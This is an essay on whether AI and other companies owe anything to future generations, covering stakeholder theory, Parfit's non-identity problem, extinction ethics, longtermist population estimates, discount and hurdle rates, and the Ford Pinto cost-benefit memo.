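Jeurissen and Keijzers (2004), in *Future Generations and Business Ethics*, complained that their field had almost entirely neglected future people. They argued that moral rights, justice and utilitarianism (the view that we should produce as much well-being as possible) all support a responsibility to future generations. In their view, companies share this responsibility and should therefore count future generations among their stakeholders. They analysed two cases, finite energy sources and biodiversity, in which a company can use up something that later people will need. They also proposed a "third arena", alongside government and the market, in which companies would join a debate about protecting future people's interests.

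Each company can easily leave a shared responsibility to the others. An oil company can say, often truthfully, that a competitor will pump whatever oil it doesn't, and the AI employees who signed the July statement said much the same about slowing down alone. A debate in a third arena would also give future people only token weight unless its conclusions could change what a company does.

*Extended stakeholder theory* (Zsolnai, 2006) relies on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who thought that modern technology had changed what people are responsible for. According to transnational.live's *The Imperative of Responsibility* (2023), Jonas rewrote Kant's central moral principle to require that the effects of our actions be compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". A parent has to care for a newborn who gives nothing back, and on Zsolnai's view a business has a similar one-way duty to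 care for the beings its activities affect, including future generations. This removes the obstacle in Phillips's theory, since the child born in 2090 doesn't need to have contributed anything.

A duty of care towards everyone doesn't tell a manager what to do when helping one party endangers another. An AI model that speeds up vaccine research might also help someone design a virus, so both releasing it and withholding it could threaten the permanence of human life. Nikitina and Treshchevsky (2010) found that applying Jonas's first imperative to corporate responsibility led to inconsistent results. They thought these difficulties called for making the present, rather than the future, the object of responsibility.

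### Start with the next generation?

In *The Challenge of Future Generations for Business Ethics*, Arenas and Rodrigo (2013) suggest that firms should concentrate on generations that overlap with people now alive. In a 2016 article, they call these the "next" generations and include people who come shortly afterwards. In *Why firms are unable to think about future generations*, from Esade, the business school where he teaches, Arenas asks how anyone can expect managers to consider their obligations to people living in the year 3415. He says that moral motivation fades with distance and that even philosophers who believe in duties to remote generations admit this.

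A child born in 2090 is close enough in time to benefit. An engineer who is 25 in 2026 would be 89 when that child is born.

Arenas and Rodrigo offer four reasons for a firm to care about people like this child. A firm with a sense of its own history will want successors to carry on its projects. Its managers want their careers to make sense as part of a longer story, which is harder if the firm later does something shameful. Employees, customers and investors have children, and wouldn't willingly cooperate with a firm if they knew its actions would hurt those children. Finally, the firm has benefited from earlier generations and can't return the benefit to them, so it should pass it on, much as people give blood without expecting anything from the recipient.

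The argument about people's children looks the most useful, because employees can withhold their work and customers their business. However, Hubinger still works at Anthropic despite his own estimate of the danger. He may well think his work lowers the risk, which would be a good reason to stay, but it would also mean that parents can keep cooperating with a company even when they think its industry is endangering their children. The argument also does little for the farmer's grandchildren, unless somebody at the company happens to care about them.

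A larger problem is that a manager's lack of interest in the year 3415 doesn't settle what the company owes to people living then. The political theorist Avner de-Shalit suggested in 1995 that even if we have no duty to make remote generations better off, we may still have a duty not to do them obvious and considerable harm. Arenas and Rodrigo mention this duty but don't pursue it. It is more relevant to an AI company, because a future child's claim is to be spared harm rather than to share in the profits.

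### Claims that begin later

Some philosophers think future people can't have claims on us. Richard De George wrote in 1981 that "future generations by definition do not exist now" and so cannot now have anything, including rights.

Suppose an electrician takes a dangerous short cut while wiring a school in 2026, and in 2040 the wiring starts a fire that kills a girl born in 2032. It would be strange for the electrician to defend himself by saying that she didn't exist when he did the work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* answers De George similarly, arguing that future people will have rights when they exist, that those rights will protect the interests they have then, and that we can damage those interests now.

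A related objection is that we don't know who future people will be. The electrician didn't know the girl's name either, but he still owed safe wiring to whoever would use the building. The same reasoning helps with Freeman and Reed's definitions, where the word "identifiable" would otherwise exclude the girl.

The objection is stronger for people who accept the will theory of rights, which H. L. A. Hart defended. On that theory, having a right means being able to control someone else's duty, by insisting on it or letting them off. Someone born in 2090 can't do either in 2026, but neither can a baby, and most people think babies have rights. The rival interest theory handles both cases better, because it requires only that the duty protect one of the person's interests.

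### The town next to the waste site

The British philosopher Derek Parfit found a more difficult problem, called the non-identity problem. In one of his examples, a community chooses a cheap policy that is likely to end in a catastrophe long afterwards. Charlotte Unruh retells it in *The scope of the non-identity problem* (Intergenerational Justice Review, 2019). Here is a version with a company and some dates.

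In 2026 a power company has to bury nuclear waste. It chooses a cheap site near a geological fault over a safe but more expensive one, and electricity bills stay low. Because of the low bills, a factory opens in the nearby town, people move there for work, and some of them meet and have children. In 2226 an earthquake cracks the waste store, and radiation kills a 50-year-old woman called Ana and thousands of her neighbours.

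If the company had paid for the safe site, the factory would have opened somewhere else, and Ana's ancestors would never have met there. Even couples who still got together would have conceived at slightly different moments, from different sperm cells, so they would have had different children. After 200 years, almost nobody in the town would be the same person.

Ordinary policies affect which people are born. The European Commission has found that its Erasmus student exchange programme may have led to more than a million babies, most of whom would probably not exist otherwise. A successful AI product that changes where people study and work will presumably affect this too.

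Ana therefore can't say that the company's choice made her worse off. It killed her at 50, but without it she would never have lived, and her 50 years were well worth having. The same is true of every other victim. If we also accept what philosophers call the person-affecting intuition, in Parfit's words that "what is bad must be bad for someone", then the company did nothing wrong when it buried nuclear waste in an earthquake zone.

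A few philosophers accept that conclusion. Most think that something in the argument is mistaken, but they disagree about what it is.

One reply is to drop the person-affecting intuition and judge a choice by how much well-being it produces, whoever enjoys it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* calls the standard version of this the total theory. On this theory, the company did wrong because the people near a safe site would have had better lives than Ana and her neighbours. But it also implies, awkwardly, that a huge population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller population of very happy people, because its total well-being could be greater. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

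Another reply is to change the definition of harm. On the threshold view, a company harms someone if it causes them to live below a standard that everyone is entitled to, even if they would otherwise not have existed. Ana died of radiation poisoning, so she was below any sensible standard. The threshold alone is not enough, because a thief who steals a millionaire's sports car clearly harms him but leaves him far above the standard. Supporters of the view can therefore say that an act harms someone if it leaves them either below the standard or worse off than they would have been.

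The threshold view helps less when a company fails to do something good. Unruh imagines a policy that would slightly lower living standards for a few centuries and bring later people certain benefits. If we reject it, the people who miss out would not have existed under it, and they may live above the threshold anyway. Unruh thinks we should still choose the better policy, and that a full solution must explain failures to benefit people as well as harms.

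Some other contributors to the same journal issue doubt that the problem matters much outside philosophy. Jörg Tremmel argues that a single climate policy often has too little causal influence on who is born to matter by legal or scientific standards, but Thomas Bontly finds that the effect is real and highly significant. Michael Rose points out that politicians don't deal with citizens' interests one by one anyway.

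Rose's point seems right for companies too. An engineer assessing the waste site would estimate how many people will live near it in 2226, and wouldn't care whether one of them was Ana. The problem also stops applying once the people affected have been born. If the company learns in 2200 that the store is cracking and does nothing, it harms Ana in the ordinary sense, because she is already 24. An AI company makes new decisions every year, so it can't rely for long on the excuse that its earlier decisions determined who was born.

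### When the victims are never born

Ana's case assumes that there will be people in 2226. If AI kills everyone in 2030, no child will be born in 2090 who could complain about dying or about growing up in a ruined world. The replies about future rights don't cover this case, because those rights protect people who will exist at some point. The threshold view doesn't cover it either, since someone who never exists isn't below a threshold. Few philosophers think that a merely possible person has a right to be born. If possible people had that right, couples who decided not to have children would be wronging someone.

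We can still condemn extinction, but for different reasons, and the people it would wrong are different too. We can separate the reasons by comparing an AI that kills everyone next year with a virus that leaves everyone healthy but infertile. Both end humanity, but with the virus nobody dies early.

| What matters | AI kills everyone next year | No more children, but nobody dies early |
|---|---|---|
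| Rights of people who will exist later | No objection, because there are none | No objection, because there are none |
| Deaths of existing people | Wrong: about eight billion deaths | No objection |
| Projects of existing people | Wrong | Wrong, because many projects lose their point |
| All possible good lives | Wrong, mainly because of lives that never happen | Wrong for nearly the same reason |
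| The continuation of humanity | Wrong | Wrong |

Killing eight billion people is enough to condemn an AI company, whether or not future people count. But if only existing people count, a gamble that risks extinction can look attractive. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) examines this gamble and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone now alive will die anyway.

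In Bostrom's simplest model, you have 40 years left to live, and a successful superintelligence would raise your life expectancy to 1,400 years. You gain expected years of life if your chance of surviving its launch is greater than 40 in 1,400, or just under 3 percent. On that basis, you should accept a 97 percent chance that everybody dies. His fuller models allow for progress in safety and for people valuing distant years less, and still often favour accepting a high probability of catastrophe.

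Bostrom doesn't present this calculation as a final verdict. In the online preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he set aside the perspective of minimizing existential risk for its own sake. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper worried that people would quote the calculation as an argument for speed anyway. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend counting only existing people as the correct view, but that it might be one component of a more plausible one. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström still reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

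The result also depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If the treatment never reached the farmer abroad, she would take the risk of the surgery with no hope of the cure.

Existing people care about more than how long they live. Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what we value depends on other people living after us. A scientist working on a cancer drug that won't be ready for 40 years would have little reason to continue if she knew no more children would be born. On this account, a company that ends humanity wrongs the scientist by making her work pointless, even if she lives to be 90. Lukas Meyer, Janna Thompson and others add that we owe respect to people's future-oriented projects and to what earlier generations passed down. We owe this duty to the living and the dead, though future people would benefit from it.

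Catriona McKinnon goes further and argues that creating a way for humanity to go extinct is bad even if extinction never happens, because it undermines people's security. If she is right, the farmer already has a complaint against a company that endangers her, whatever the outcome. These arguments are attractive because they don't depend on the interests of people who may never exist. Their weakness is that the wrong depends on the attitudes of people alive now. If everyone alive stopped caring about the future, Scheffler's objection to the infertility virus would largely disappear.

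People who accept the total theory don't have this problem, because they count the good lives that extinction would prevent. But they have no special reason to prefer human lives. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary, argues that if AIs could be conscious and much happier than people, the total theory might favour replacing us with them. It cites a paper by Bostrom and Carl Shulman that discusses a compromise in which extremely happy digital minds get 99.99 percent of resources and humans get the rest.

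The commentary is less convincing when it claims that AI companies are full of people who might act on this. Part of its evidence is who lived with or married whom, and part is an estimate by the Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior. But the philosophical point doesn't depend on who works at AI companies. Someone who objects to extinction only because it reduces total well-being has to accept extinction if the replacement is happy enough.

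Jonas's imperative avoids this by valuing human life in particular. It rules out both the killer AI and the virus, however happy anybody would have been. But it treats humanity's survival as valuable in itself, and humanity in general isn't a party with a claim on a company. The child born in 2090 could, like Ana, have a claim over damage the child lives to suffer. The child also has a stake in not being prevented from existing, but only if possible people count.

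### One hundred trillion people

If possible people count, there may be an enormous number of them. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that effects on the far future are often the most important consideration when we choose what to do. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper calculates how many future people there could be. The Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, or ten million centuries. With ten billion lives in each century, that makes 100 quadrillion people. If humanity has only a 0.1 percent chance of lasting that long, the expected number of future people is still at least 100 trillion.

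That is 12,500 future people for every person now alive. If each of them counts as much as you do, reducing the chance of extinction by one in 12,500 is worth as much as saving everyone on Earth.

Other estimates are very different. Thornley (2022) also notes in the *Summary* that humanity would have over 200,000 years left if it lasted as long as a typical mammal species. At ten billion lives per century, that would be 20 trillion people. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, puts the expected number at around 10^30, because future people might spread to other galaxies and live mostly in digital form. Children born on Earth in 2090 would then make up almost none of the total.

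These numbers also depend on humanity becoming very safe. If the chance of extinction stayed at 1 percent per century, humanity would last about 100 centuries on average, and we should expect one trillion future people. If it stayed at 10 percent per decade, roughly Hubinger's figure, humanity would last about one century on average, and we should expect only ten billion. So anyone who uses the figure of 100 trillion to argue for caution about AI has to believe that the danger is serious now and might almost vanish later, which could be true but needs an argument.

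Whether future people count can determine whether a company should delay building superintelligence. Suppose that waiting ten years would reduce the chance of extinction by one percentage point, and that superintelligence, if it went well, would immediately stop everyone from dying. About 60 million people die each year, so about 600 million would die during the wait. If only the eight billion people now alive count, waiting saves 80 million lives in expectation, and the company should go ahead. If 100 trillion future people count as well, waiting saves about a trillion, and the company should wait.

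A company could instead count future people up to some limit. In this example, it would choose to wait once it counted more than 52 billion of them, or about five centuries of births. If it followed Arenas and Rodrigo and counted, say, the next ten billion people, waiting would save 180 million lives, but the company would still go ahead, even though it had counted the child born in 2090.

Any limit on how far into the future people count as stakeholders needs a justification. It would be odd if a person born in 2500 counted fully and one born in 2600 didn't count at all. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley argue that the moral importance of what happens doesn't depend on when it happens. Instead of setting a cutoff, economists often reduce future benefits by a yearly percentage, but that percentage needs a justification too.

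The most reasonable excuse for a limit is that we can't predict the distant effects of our choices. Nobody knows how a new motorway will affect people in 2600. Extinction is an exception, because if humanity died out in 2030, there would be no people in 2600.

Another possible justification comes from Jan Narveson, who said that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. If he is right, the limit for extinction should be zero, because preventing extinction mostly adds people. John Broome thinks this neutrality is untenable once stated precisely. Even if it could be defended, large numbers would still matter to some decisions about AI. As Southan (2022) explains, Greaves and MacAskill also argue from the value of improving the lives of a future population of roughly fixed size. If AI helped a dictatorship last for thousands of years, its subjects would exist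 and have good reason to complain.

### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

Multiplying stakes this large by a probability can give strange results. On Newberry's estimate of 10^30 future lives, a one in 100 quintillion chance of preventing extinction would be worth ten billion lives, more than the number of people alive today. A company that acted on this calculation could sacrifice almost anyone's interests for a chance far too small to measure. Philosophers call this willingness to bet everything on tiny probabilities fanaticism.

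Some philosophers, including Bradley Monton, think we may reasonably ignore very small probabilities. Others recommend extra caution about risky bets, or about bets whose probabilities we don't know. But small risks add up, even when each one looks small enough to ignore. If an AI company makes 1,000 decisions and each carries a separate one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, the total risk is about one in 1,000.

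The evidence behind a probability also matters. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that efforts in the 1980s and 1990s to detect dangerous asteroids cost about 14 cents per expected life saved. The chance of an impact was tiny, but astronomers can estimate it by counting craters and tracking orbits, whereas nobody has comparable evidence about AI risk.

If insiders are even roughly right, the overall danger from AI isn't tiny, but a single safety measure may reduce it by only a tiny amount. Suppose a new test costs $10 million and reduces the chance of extinction by one in a billion. Counting only people now alive, it saves eight lives in expectation, at $1.25 million each. Counting 100 trillion future people, it saves about 100,000, at $100 each. But nobody could check whether the test reduced the risk by one in a billion, did nothing, or made things slightly worse, so a company could use the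 same calculation to justify almost any project it already wanted.

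## How do discount rates and short horizons shrink future people's interests?

A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which companies and governments reduce a future cost or benefit when they compare it with a present one. They are more likely to use a discount rate than to pick a date after which people stop counting, which they rarely do. Each year's reduction may be small, but over a century or two the result can be much the same as a cutoff.

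### A billion dollars in 50 years

At a discount rate of r, the *present value* of a sum X that arrives in t years is

PV = X / (1 + r)^t

Suppose a company's product will cause $1 billion of harm in 2076, 50 years from now. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the company divides $1 billion by 1.03 fifty times, so the harm counts as about $228 million today. At 15 percent, it counts as about $900,000.

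The $228 million makes sense as a sum to set aside. If the company invests it today and earns 3 percent a year, it will have $1 billion to pay the victims in 2076.

Suppose a $50 million safeguard would prevent the harm. At a 3 percent discount rate the company should buy it, but at 15 percent it shouldn't, even if the harm were 50 times as large. The victims' interests therefore have very little weight in the decision at the higher rate.

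### Four reasons to discount

There are three reasons to discount that don't treat people as less important because of when they live. Capital earns a return, which is how $228 million becomes a billion. Economies also grow, and if people in 2076 are much richer than we are, an extra $100 will do less for them. Finally, a forecast about 2076 may be wrong.

Pure time preference shrinks future people's interests by discounting wellbeing itself, so a broken leg in 2076 counts for less than an equally painful one today, even if we are certain it will happen and the victim is no richer than we are.

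Economists usually combine growth and pure time preference in a formula that takes its name from Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and economist:

r = δ + ηg

Here δ (delta) is the rate of pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η (eta) measures how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. An extra dollar does half as much good for someone who is twice as rich if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

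Two people can therefore agree on a rate of 3 percent for different reasons. Suppose both expect growth of 2 percent a year. One sets δ at zero and η at 1.5, so she discounts benefits to a child born in 2090 only because the child will probably be richer than us. The other sets δ at 1 percent and η at 1, so he discounts them for that reason and also because he thinks the child matters less.

The return on capital has no separate term because it equals r in a simple model economy, where people save until the return just makes up for waiting. Real markets don't fit this model exactly, which is one reason governments have used more than one rate.

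The growth term also depends on the future being richer. If a disaster made people poorer by 1 percent a year, with δ at zero and η at 1, the discount rate would be minus 1 percent, and a dollar of harm in 2076 would count for more than a dollar of harm today.

### Is a later broken leg less bad?

In his 1928 paper on how much a nation should save, Ramsey called pure time preference "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. He had once expressed a different view in private. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* quote an after-dinner talk to the Apostles, a Cambridge discussion society, in which he said that the world would one day cool and everything would die, but that "its present value at compound interest is almost nothing". It's unclear whether he later changed his mind or was just being more proper in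 a journal.

In *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate* (1981), Derek Parfit examined the usual defences of discounting. He objected to most of them on the grounds that time only roughly tracks what we care about, so we should count that directly. If a forecast may be wrong, we should discount it for being improbable, not for being about the distant future. Some predictions become more likely with time, such as the prediction that an earthquake will eventually crack a waste store on a geological fault.

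The return on capital similarly fails to justify discounting things nobody can invest. In one of Parfit's examples, a new airport would destroy a stretch of beautiful countryside. Nobody can invest next year's enjoyment of the view, so the return on capital is no reason to give the same enjoyment in 20 years less weight.

He makes a narrow exception for compensation. If a policy will cause genetic deformities and we intend to compensate the victims, compensating for later deformities costs us less now, because the money has longer to grow. The later deformities are still just as bad for the children. If we know we won't pay, perhaps because nobody will be able to tell which deformities the policy caused, this reason for discounting no longer applies, but using a discount rate can hide that.

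John Broome thinks much of the quarrel between economists and philosophers over discounting is a misunderstanding. In *Discounting the future* (1994), he points out that economists often have in mind goods that people buy and sell, while philosophers have in mind wellbeing, and that one can consistently discount those goods without discounting wellbeing. A tonne of rice for delivery in 2076 may be worth less than a tonne today, but it doesn't follow that hunger will hurt less then. Even for marketed goods, he finds the case for discounting "severely limited".

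Some economists reply that without a discount rate, a tiny benefit that lasted forever could justify any sacrifice today. Parfit answers that we should limit the sacrifice directly. Suppose we could prevent either a minor catastrophe soon or a major one much later. Even if both required the same sacrifice from us, a high enough discount rate would lead us to prevent the minor one.

Others argue that in a democracy, if voters care less about the distant future, their government should too. That might be a reason for the government not to overrule its voters, but it doesn't show that the voters are right. An AI company can't easily use this argument, because the public didn't elect it.

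A more promising reply appeals to partiality. Parents may favour their own children over strangers, so perhaps we may favour our children's generation over people born in 2500. In a talk, Mogensen reports that the economist Nicholas Stern called this the "only ethical argument for positive δ that has some traction" in 2008, and traces the idea to several economists, possibly starting with Kenneth Arrow. Parfit objected that partiality doesn't excuse grave harms. He also argued that it should level off, which a constant discount rate never does, because we have no reason to care more about the fifth generation after us than about the sixth. In *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, Mogensen finds neither objection convincing and suggests that moral philosophers favour a zero rate partly because they have neglected reasons based on partiality.

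For an AI company, though, Parfit's point about grave harms seems right to me. A mother may pay for her son's schooling and not another child's, but she may not drive more carelessly past the other child's school.

Discounting wellbeing also affects people who are already alive. Crooked Timber's *“Future generations” are already here* (2012) makes this point in its title and offers what it calls a knockdown argument against discounting wellbeing. A girl born this year will turn 50 in 2076. If we discounted her wellbeing at 3 percent a year, a broken leg on her fiftieth birthday would count less than a quarter as much as the same injury to her mother today.

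### What governments use

The US government has recently changed its discount rates twice. In 2003 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies analysing regulations to use 3 percent for lost consumption and 7 percent for lost investment. In 2023 it replaced both with 2 percent. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell notes that OMB estimated the default rate in almost the same way as in 2003 but with newer numbers, so the fall from 3 percent to 2 didn't require anyone to care more about future people.

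The 2 percent rate was dropped after President Trump ordered OMB to bring back the 2003 version of Circular A-4. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that OMB did so in February 2025. Our $1 billion harm in 2076 counts as $372 million at 2 percent and $34 million at 7 percent.

OMB's regulatory office, OIRA, also uses the 7 percent rate in the accounts it keeps under Trump's order. In an example from OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, an ongoing cost of $200 million counts as $187 million if it starts in 2025 and $163 million if it starts in 2027, so an agency can make a rule look cheaper by delaying it. OMB also publishes lower rates, which for 2026 range from 3.4 percent over three years to 4.1 percent over 30, including inflation (OMB, 2026). But these are for decisions such as whether to lease or buy, and OMB's *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of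 Federal Programs* (2026) rules out using them for regulation.

EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* says that experts in economics and philosophy widely support a 2 percent discount rate. EDGI favours stronger environmental protection, so it has an interest in a low rate. Even if it's right about the experts, their agreement doesn't show that they think later people matter less, because growth of 2 percent and an η of 1 produce a 2 percent rate when δ is zero.

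ArentFox Schiff's *New White House Guidance Moves ‘Social Cost of Carbon’ Metric* reports that the 2003 rules direct agencies to consider domestic costs and benefits, not global ones. If so, the death of the farmer abroad wouldn't count in the calculation at any discount rate.

### What companies require

Companies usually call their discount rate a hurdle rate, the lowest return they will accept on a new project. In the autumn of 1990, James Poterba and Lawrence Summers surveyed the chief executives of Fortune 1,000 firms. *A CEO Survey of U.S. Companies' Time Horizons and Hurdle Rates* gives the average hurdle rate as 12.2 percent after inflation, well above what shareholders had typically earned. The executives also thought their main rivals in Europe and Asia had longer time horizons.

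The best recent evidence comes from what managers tell investors. For *Corporate Discount Rates*, Gormsen and Huber (2025) had a team read 74,000 paragraphs from conference calls between 2002 and 2021, which yielded 2,728 discount rates from 1,284 firms. The rates averaged 15.7 percent, while the firms' own estimates of their cost of capital averaged only 8.4 percent. In 2014, for example, the software company Intuit put its cost of capital at 9 or 9.5 percent and its hurdle rate at 15 percent.

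The 15.7 percent figure overstates the gap, because many firms leave head-office costs out of a project's budget and compensate by requiring a higher return. When Gormsen and Huber were sure that a firm had included those costs, the average was 11.5 percent. Only about 1 percent of calls mention a discount rate, and the firms that mention one are unusually large. But managers have reason to be accurate, since lawyers can quote the calls in court.

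Firms also change their rates slowly. After three or four years, only a third of the rates were different. *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment*, Gormsen and Huber's (2025) summary of their research, reports that the average gap between American firms' hurdle rates and their cost of capital grew from 3 percentage points in 2002 to 5 in 2020.

A high hurdle rate isn't always short-sighted. *The Cross-Section of Hurdle Rates for Capital Budgeting* (Jagannathan, Meier and Tarhan) links the extra percentage points to the value of being able to wait. A firm that builds a factory today gives up the chance to learn first whether anyone will want its products. The same reasoning would favour delaying the release of an AI model that a company couldn't recall, but a firm that cares only about profit would count only what it might learn about profit by waiting.

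A high discount rate discourages a company from building a data centre that will take 20 years to pay for itself, and from funding safety research that will take just as long. It can encourage recklessness when the profits come early and the harm comes late. Managers demand high returns partly because future income is uncertain, but if they apply the same rate to an uncertain harm, they give the harm less weight because it is uncertain, whereas a cautious person would give it more.

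### Missing the target

Hurdle rates apply to projects that last for years, but managers also answer to investors every quarter. *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) reports a late 2003 survey of 401 financial executives, along with interviews of others. Of those surveyed, 78 percent said they would give up some economic value for smoother earnings.

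They also asked the executives what their companies might do if they were about to miss an earnings target near the end of a quarter. Eighty percent said they would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55 percent would delay a new project even at a small cost in value. Only 8 percent would change their accounting assumptions. Technology companies were more willing than others to cut spending (90 percent against 79) and to delay projects (72 percent against 53). Judging from the percentages, though, there were only about 40 technology companies.

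The response rate was just 10.4 percent, and people don't always do what they say in surveys. In their defence, the executives said that markets punish small misses so severely that giving up a little value can be the lesser evil. One said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." The Fuqua School of Business' *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value* suggests that executives may have been so frank because they wanted the system to change, which could also have led them to overstate the problem.

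A manager can cut spending on safety testing in a bad quarter without anyone outside the company noticing. An AI company that goes public will presumably face more pressure to make such cuts.

### Patient investors

The law professor Mark Roe and the economist Steven Kaplan doubt that the stock market is as short-sighted as this suggests. Kaplan points out that critics have complained about short-termism for decades. If they were right, corporate profits should have suffered by now, but profits have been strong. Roe notes that investors have paid high prices for technology companies whose large profits were still many years away.

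AI investment in 2026 fits their view, because investors are paying for chips and data centres long before anyone knows whether the profits will cover the cost. Gormsen and Huber's figures partly support it too. If firms can raise money at 8.4 percent and still demand returns of 11.5 percent or more, managers may be less patient than the people who fund them.

This is a good answer to the complaint that companies neglect their own future, but it does little for a child born in 2090. An investor who waits 20 years for a profit does so because she will receive it. If the company never has to pay for a harm in 2090, that harm doesn't reduce her profit, even at a discount rate of zero.

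### If the catastrophe comes within ten years

Most arguments about discounting concern slow problems such as climate change. An AI catastrophe could come much sooner, in which case discounting would matter less for people now alive. The table shows how several discount rates change the weight given to a harm in ten years, a harm in 50 years, and the loss of all the people who would never be born if humanity died out today. The last column assumes ten billion births per century forever if humanity survived, and discounts each life by its year of birth.

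| Discount rate | Example | $1 billion harm in 10 years | $1 billion harm in 50 years | Everyone not yet born counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | US regulators, 2023 version | $820 million | $372 million | 5 billion people |
| 3% | US regulators, lower current rate | $744 million | $228 million | 3.3 billion people |
| 7% | US regulators, higher current rate | $508 million | $34 million | 1.4 billion people |
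| 11.5% | Companies that include head-office costs | $337 million | $4.3 million | 870 million people |
| 15% | Close to the average in Gormsen and Huber | $247 million | $0.9 million | 670 million people |

(The company rates include inflation, so they would be a few points lower on the same basis as the others.)

At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the deaths of eight billion people ten years from now count as about six billion deaths today. Even at 15 percent, they count as about two billion, which is more than enough reason to reject a gamble. Discounting therefore doesn't justify an AI company ignoring the danger to the investor, the employee, the user and the farmer.

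Discounting shrinks future people's interests far more than those of people alive today. There could be trillions of future people, and without discounting each would count as much as a person alive now. At a discount rate of 3 percent, all of them together count for less than half as much as the people now alive, however long humanity might have lasted. At 15 percent, everyone born after 2090 counts as about 87,000 people.

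Discounting can reverse a decision. In the earlier example of a ten-year delay to superintelligence, waiting was better only if the company counted more than 52 billion future people. With ten billion births per century, any discount rate on lives above about 0.2 percent a year brings the discounted total below that, which makes going ahead the better choice.

Most of the reasons for a 3 percent discount rate don't apply to lives, though. A life can't be invested to earn a return, and dying is no less bad for someone who is rich. Apart from uncertainty, only pure time preference (δ) could justify counting later lives for less, so anyone who applies the whole rate to lives is treating all of it as δ.

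Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change used a δ of 0.1 percent a year to allow for the chance that humanity won't survive. That's reasonable when assessing pollution, which can't hurt people in 2090 if there aren't any. But it would be circular for an AI company to discount future people's interests because its own models might cause extinction. If those models created a 10 percent chance of extinction every decade, a child born in 2090 would count for about half as much as someone today, and even less if the company became more dangerous.

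Compensation doesn't help either. A company could invest $228 million now against a catastrophe in 2076, but if the catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to receive the money. A smaller disaster would leave survivors, but it could easily bankrupt the company, and limited liability would protect the shareholders from paying the rest. In Parfit's terms, we would know in advance that most of the compensation would never come, so the lower cost of compensating later victims gives the company no reason to care less about them.

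## What happens when a company puts a price on lives?

A discount rate sets how much a death in 2076 counts compared with a death today. To compare either death with the cost of a safety test, a company also needs to put a dollar value on it. Economists use the *value of a statistical life*, the dollar value per death avoided, which they infer from how much people pay to slightly reduce their own risk of dying, or accept to slightly increase it.

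### Where the price comes from

Suppose 10,000 roofers each face a one-in-10,000 chance of dying at work this year, and each earns $910 more than people in similar but safer jobs. On average one of them will die, and together they receive $9.1 million for taking the risk. The value of a statistical life is therefore $9.1 million. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) gives a version of this example, with the value US transport regulators used at the time.

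The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), on a page updated in March 2026, now gives a higher figure of $14.2 million for 2025. At that price, a safety rule that costs $1 billion is worth having if it saves at least 71 lives.

Viscusi puts the value of a statistical life at roughly ten times a worker's lifetime earnings. Courts use much lower figures, because damages mainly replace a family's losses, which are mostly earnings. A company that prices lives by what it would pay in court will therefore spend too little on safety.

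### What the Pinto document was for

The most notorious case of a company pricing lives is the Ford Pinto, a small car of the 1970s whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. In the popular story, Ford calculated that compensating burned customers would cost less than fixing the Pinto for $11 a car, so it left the car unchanged. The journalist Mark Dowie made the story famous in *Mother Jones* in 1977, using figures from a 1973 Ford document.

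| | Number | Value or cost each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36 million |
| Serious burn injuries avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.5 million |
| Cars and light trucks to change | 12.5 million | $11 | $137.5 million |

The figures are real, but the story is wrong about their purpose. Ford wrote the memo for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator, to argue against a proposed rule on fuel leaks. Gary Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, corrected the story in a 1991 article, *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*. According to a summary of his findings on the legal blog Overlawyered, the memo covered American cars in general, not just Fords. It dealt with rollovers, while the Pinto's problem was rear-end collisions. It compared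 costs and benefits for society and didn't estimate what Ford would pay in lawsuits. The $200,000 figure came from the regulator, which had based it mostly on lost earnings.

Scholars have also repeated the popular version of the Pinto story. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun describes a decision not to make an $11 change to each car.

The correction doesn't clear Ford. In 1981 a California appeals court found that the company had known from crash tests that the Pinto's tank was vulnerable and put off cheap fixes to save money. The table's price for a life is also a serious weakness. With the other entries unchanged, the $11 change would have been worth making at any value above about $690,000 per death, or around $5.3 million in today's money, which is well below the current official figure.

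### Jurors punish the arithmetic

In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) asked almost 500 people eligible for jury service to consider a car accident. In some versions, the carmaker had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the harm it would prevent. Participants were more likely to award punitive damages, extra money meant to punish, against companies that had done this analysis. Doing the analysis well didn't help, and participants imposed larger penalties when a company used a higher value of life, as government agencies do, apparently because they took the company's number as a starting point.

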